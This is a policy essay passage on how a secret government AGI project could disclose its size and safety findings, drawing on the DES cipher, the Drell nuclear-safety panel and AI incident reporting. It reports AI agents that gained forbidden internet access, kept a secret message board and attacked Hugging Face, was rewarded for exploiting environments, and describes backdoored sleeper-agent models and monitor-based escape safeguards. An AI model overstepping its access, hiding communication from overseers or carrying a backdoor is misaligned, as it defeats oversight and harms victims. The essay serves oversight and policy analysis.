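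Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centers at several sites. This plan probably overlaps with the infrastructure request.

The infrastructure request was part of a bill that had not passed by November 2026 and that analysts thought was probably dead, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Congress and the public at least saw the size of the plan before the government spent the money. They know less about the people who would use the infrastructure. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged it to share more information with the public, as its predecessor did, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger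 after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### Can a government hide a data center?

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs around 140 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site that large needs power lines or generators, and all the electricity it uses becomes heat. Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite photographs of their cooling equipment, together with construction permits and companies' statements. Outsiders can also catch false claims. In 2025, environmental lawyers in Memphis used aerial thermal images to show that 33 gas turbines at xAI's data center were giving off heat, although the mayor had said only 15 were running.

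A government has more ways to hide a large AI project than a company does. It could build on a military base, avoid local permits and generate its own power. Satellites could still detect the buildings and the heat. Independent analysts found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs. Splitting the work among ten ordinary-looking sites would conceal it better, but training one model across distant sites is harder than training it at one. The government could also rent part of a commercial data center, where photographs would not show whose model was running.

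Outsiders can estimate a rough upper limit on a country's AI computing power, but can't tell how much of it belongs to a secret project. Research on algorithms may need only a few chips, so it is easy to hide. Cryptographic proof of how the project used its chips could give outsiders some of this information if the government cooperated.

### Would publishing the size start a race?

If a rival learned that the United States had tripled its AGI budget, it might triple its own. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In October 1961, after the supposed Soviet lead in missiles turned out to be a myth, a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. A year later the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Khrushchev was partly trying to make up the difference.

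The usual reply is that hiding the number makes rivals assume the worst. The Federation of American Scientists argues that excessive nuclear secrecy creates mistrust and encourages worst-case planning, and the missile gap is good evidence for this.

Publishing the true size of a program calms a rival that has overestimated it and alarms one that has underestimated it. Rivals should be able to estimate the size of large data centers fairly well from satellite photographs, so an official figure would usually change their estimates only a little. Official figures would matter more for hidden spending and staff, where a country whose program is much larger than its rivals think has the strongest reason to keep quiet. If a country published only reassuring figures, rivals would soon learn to treat its silence as bad news. Publishing on a fixed schedule avoids this because rivals can't infer anything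 from the timing.

| Question | One yearly total | Regular figures split by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | Only how much the project spends | Size and priorities, but not the models |
| Understand it? | Yes, anyone can compare two years | Mostly, though computing figures need explanation |
| Keep the post after criticizing? | Readers have no post to lose | Readers have no post to lose |
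| Tell anyone outside? | Yes | Yes |
| Change a decision in time? | Only through the next budget | Sometimes, if the figures come out before a large training run |

Congress could require the second kind of disclosure every three months, with separate figures for safety work, and require the project to announce each large training run beforehand. The law would also have to define what to count, particularly for incidents. In 2022 the FBI made either 204,000 or 119,000 searches for Americans' communications under Section 702, depending on whether repeated searches are counted. Similarly, if fifty copies of a model escaped together, a project could report one incident or fifty.

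The 2007 intelligence budget law lets the President withhold the total intelligence budget, but only by telling the intelligence committees, in an unclassified statement, that publishing it would damage national security. If Congress set a similar rule for an AGI project and required the statement to be published, a president who wanted to hide the project's growth would have to say publicly that disclosing its total budget would damage national security.

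## Publishing safety findings while withholding capabilities

A safety program's size shows how much a government spends, but not whether its models are safe. A classified project could help outsiders judge the models' safety by publishing its safety findings and keeping secret what makes its AI powerful. Kokotajlo's case against secret development depends partly on this division, since he would publish the safety case and keep the weights secure.

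The proposal assumes that people can separate safety findings from information about capabilities. They often can, but explaining why a model misbehaves may reveal how the project trained it, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful.

### Five kinds of output

| Output | What outsiders gain | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and incident reports | Warning of problems their own models may share, and a check on the managers | Weak points in the project's defenses, until staff repair them |
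| Evaluation results | Evidence of how often a model deceives people or helps with an attack | Knowledge of what is now possible |
| The safety case | An argument that experts can search for gaps | Little, unless the evidence describes training or safeguards |
| Alignment methods (ways of training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) | Safer models everywhere | The same methods, and sometimes better products |
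| Test models built to misbehave | Something to practice detection on | Ways to hide bad behavior in a model |

Incident reports are the easiest safety findings to publish. Software companies already have a routine for disclosing flaws: whoever finds one tells the maker first and publishes once the maker has had time to fix it. On July 6, 2026, OpenAI told the developer of one program about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and it discussed the flaw at a security conference about a month later.

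Some evaluation results are harder to handle because they are both safety findings and capability results. The public needs to know if a model can plan a biological attack, but publishing that would also show rivals how far the project has got. The project could say only that the model had crossed a danger threshold and which safeguards it had added, but outsiders would also need to know the threshold in advance. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, xAI was the only leading developer in September 2025 that had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and even xAI had not said which scores would make it act.

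A project might argue in its safety case that a model can't escape because it runs on isolated computers and a second model monitors everything it writes. Experts could look for flaws in that argument without knowing how to build either model. The evidence is more sensitive because it would include details of the monitoring. The project could put the evidence in a classified annex, but readers would then have to take it on trust.

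Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave so they can study the problem under controlled conditions. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Outsiders can use such a model to test whether their methods would catch a hidden flaw, though a foreign agency could use the training method to sabotage somebody else's model. A state project would give away less if it built its test models from an old public model, since the weights would contain none of its own advances.

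### When a safety method makes better products

Training on human feedback is the best-known alignment method that also increased what models could do for users. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula, so they asked people which of two short clips showed better behavior and trained the system on the answers. With less than an hour of these judgments, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

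OpenAI later applied the method to language models. People ranked a model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained the first model to earn high scores from the second. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November and started a commercial race.

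An official deciding in 2017 whether to release the method would have seen a paper about simulated robots and video games, and would probably have classed it as safety research. The effect of publication is less clear. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that cruder techniques would have worked nearly as well, and that the research therefore sped up AI products only modestly.

Other methods would make a model less capable. In an example from the AI Futures Project essay, a company could retrain its system so that people could monitor its high-level thoughts, but this would take time and money and produce a weaker system. A rival in a hurry would ignore such a method. If the rival did adopt it, the project's own country would benefit too, because a foreign AI that escaped its developers' control could do harm anywhere. Officials should therefore ask whether a method would help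 a rival go faster, even if it is labeled "safety".

### A cipher strengthened in secret

In the 1970s, the American government published a safety claim without the reasons for it. Its standards bureau, now NIST, wanted a cipher for unclassified data, and IBM submitted the one that became DES. The NSA, which was advising the bureau, persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, less than half the original length according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. It was also involved in changes to the S-boxes, the tables that do most of the scrambling. IBM's chief designer told a public workshop that he had changed them to meet a security requirement he hadn't previously known about, but he didn't say what the requirement was.

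Some critics suspected that the NSA had added a trap door to the Data Encryption Standard, a hidden weakness that would let it read people's messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and published *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), an unclassified summary of a classified study. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The summary also included IBM's explanation that it had kept some of the design rules secret at the NSA's request. The summary didn't reveal those rules, and the suspicion continued.

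In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described their independent discovery of differential cryptanalysis, the attack that a cleared reviewer later tried on SKIPJACK. The IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the DES S-boxes to resist it, but this became public only when a team member, Coppersmith (1994), disclosed it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

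In this attack, the codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for an output difference that occurs unusually often. Each S-box has 64 possible six-bit inputs, which form 32 pairs for any chosen difference. The designers required that no more than eight of these pairs produce the same output difference, so a predicted pattern holds through an S-box at most one time in four. If the boxes behave independently, it holds through ten of them at most about once in a million attempts (4^10 ≈ 1.05 million). Breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's own machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

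The NSA had a real reason not to explain why DES was strong, because the safety finding and the capability were the same piece of knowledge. Differential cryptanalysis worked against many other ciphers, so the explanation would have taught foreign governments both how to use the attack and how to defend against it.

The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, which they couldn't evaluate. But the key length was public, and they correctly warned that faster computers would make it possible to try every 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in about four and a half days on average. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the machine's custom chips cost about $130,000. Suspicion of the NSA was partly justified, since the agency had strengthened the S-boxes but accepted a weaker key.

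An AGI project might similarly announce that it had stopped its model deceiving testers but could not say how. Outsiders would have less evidence than the critics of DES, who had the complete cipher and could try to break it. NIST credits that intense public study for the trust DES eventually earned, and chose the cipher's successor in an open competition. If the project released neither its model nor its reasons, a careful reader should give the claim little weight, even if it were true.

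### The Drell panel

Nuclear weapons provide a more encouraging precedent. In spring 1990, news came out that weapons scientists had advised against keeping a type of short-range missile on bombers on runway alert and wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in May, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the W88, the warhead for the Navy's new Trident II missile, safe and said it met all current explosive safety standards.

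The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to investigate the safety of nuclear weapons. Their chairman, Sidney Drell of Stanford, had long advised the government on such questions. They finished in December, and most of their report is public as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). They put their weapon-by-weapon review in a separate classified section.

The public part described the W88's weaknesses. The warhead lacked insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident, and it sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The panel was uncertain how likely a handling accident was to scatter radioactive material, and asked whether the country should redesign the missile while warhead production was halted for other reasons. It also criticized the government for leaving serious problems unaddressed for years after officials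 knew about them.

An American reader learned enough from this to follow the argument and doubt Cheney's assurance, while a foreign weapons designer learned which parts were near each other but not how to make any of them. Public debate continued in more detail. *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) reprinted a safety grade-sheet for the stockpile from a report to Congress by Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory. *Nuclear weapon safety* reported that most weapons in the stockpile would have to be modified or retired to meet modern criteria.

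Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded by the middle of the decade that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. The panel was only partly responsible for this, because the end of the Cold War was shrinking the arsenal anyway. The W88 also stayed in service without the redesign, and the panel started work only after newspapers had reported the problems. But Congress appointed the panel, so the weapons program didn't choose which findings counted as safety, and the panel gave reasons that outside experts could check against ordinary physics.

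### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish system cards with most major models. A system card describes the tests that the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developer chooses most of the tests and usually reports capabilities and safety together, because the capabilities help sell the model. A state project would have an incentive to keep its capabilities secret and could publish a card with the capability scores removed.

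California's SB 53 has required part of this practice since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger national security, but must keep the full version for five years and describe, as far as they can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

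The rule on redactions would suit a state project well, but the law would probably not cover one. It requires public reports only when a developer releases a model, which a classified project might never do, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. European rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that their reporting requirements may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

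The reports on that attack are the best evidence of what a developer will publish about a serious failure. OpenAI disclosed much that embarrassed it. An internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' secret message board. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Reporters could then use the company's account against it, as Axios did in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

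OpenAI also withheld a good deal. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's report contained no code and omitted both the prompt its researchers had given the agents and the alarming examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the security conference. Hugging Face, the victim, had published a shorter but more technical account with code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI left its procedures for responding to misbehaving models to a separate review.

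The independent investigators worked under terms that a government might copy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

- OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs.
- It could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work.
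- It allowed no more than thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred, and they paraphrased others for the public.
- It removed some figures, and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model, to protect its intellectual property.

The first page of the investigators' report states that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A state project could let its reviewers make the same statement with almost no risk to security.

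OpenAI roughly followed the proposal, publishing the agents' behavior but withholding details of the training that may have caused it. OpenAI said that agents based on the internal model had trained during a period when they could reach the internet and leave each other messages, and The Next Web reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Other developers can learn from this kind of mistake, but they can't check whether it fully explains what happened without the training details.

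Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. This pressure would be greater in a state project, which might be the only project the reviewers could study. One of the investigators also called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reviewer with a clearance would normally have to submit an essay like this to the government before publishing it.

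OpenAI might have published much less if nobody outside had noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The public learned about the warning signs from May and June only in August, as part of the explanation of the break-in. If a model broke the rules inside a government's sealed network, there might be no outside victim to report it.

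### Who decides what counts as safety?

The people who decide which findings count as safety and which as capabilities can shape what the public believes about the project. An official can hide a failed test by labeling the whole result a capability. If a project runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven it passes, readers can't distinguish it from a project that ran seven tests and passed them all. A government can also stop publishing altogether, as the federal testing center did.

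Even honest officials would have too much material to sort line by line in time for it to be useful. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of often unreliable analysis. The project would do better to write its public findings separately from the start, as the Drell panel did.

Publication by default would address selective reporting. The project would announce its list of safety tests in advance and publish every result on a fixed date, and an official who wanted to hold one back would have to give a written reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that technical teams report internally to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors. They would do so every few months, whenever the project scaled up its effective computing power (computing adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor,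 and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The project could publish a shorter version of the regular report, but publishing one after each increase in computing power would let a rival see how fast the project was growing.

Somebody independent would also have to settle disputes. In the early 1980s, after the quarrel over DES, American academics agreed to let the NSA see cryptography papers before publication. Submission was voluntary, and the plan included a five-member review board with a minority of NSA appointees. The reviewers asked for very few changes. A similar board could edit a state project's findings, though it would decide what the government must release rather than what professors should withhold. Its members would need clearances, which the President could withdraw. If the board published the number of findings it had withheld, with a general description of each, outsiders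 could at least see whether that number was growing.

When a finding is too useful to rivals to publish, the project could share it with vetted researchers or an ally such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They could test an alignment method on their own models, which is a better check than reading about it, and announce whether the claim held up. But each additional person might leak, and the Senate's inquiry into DES suggests that an assurance from people with clearances won't satisfy critics who can't see the reasons. Selective release is therefore better suited to models deliberately trained to misbehave and to alignment methods than to incident reports, which the project could publish.

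| Question | Findings that officials select | Publication by default with an independent editor |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer see what matters? | Only what officials choose to show | Most failures and test results, but little about the training behind them |
| Understand it? | Partly, since readers can't repeat the tests | Better, if vetted researchers can repeat them |
| Keep the post after criticizing? | Readers have no post to lose | The same for readers, but the editor needs protection |
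| Tell anyone outside? | Yes | Yes |
| Change a decision in time? | Rarely | Sometimes, if publication has to come first |

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their findings four weeks after their first visit, much faster than declassification but still after the damage was done. A safety case can be published earlier because the project has to write it before putting a model to work. If Congress required the project to publish the argument two weeks before using the model, with the sensitive evidence in an annex for cleared reviewers, outside experts would have a chance to find mistakes while officials could still act on them.
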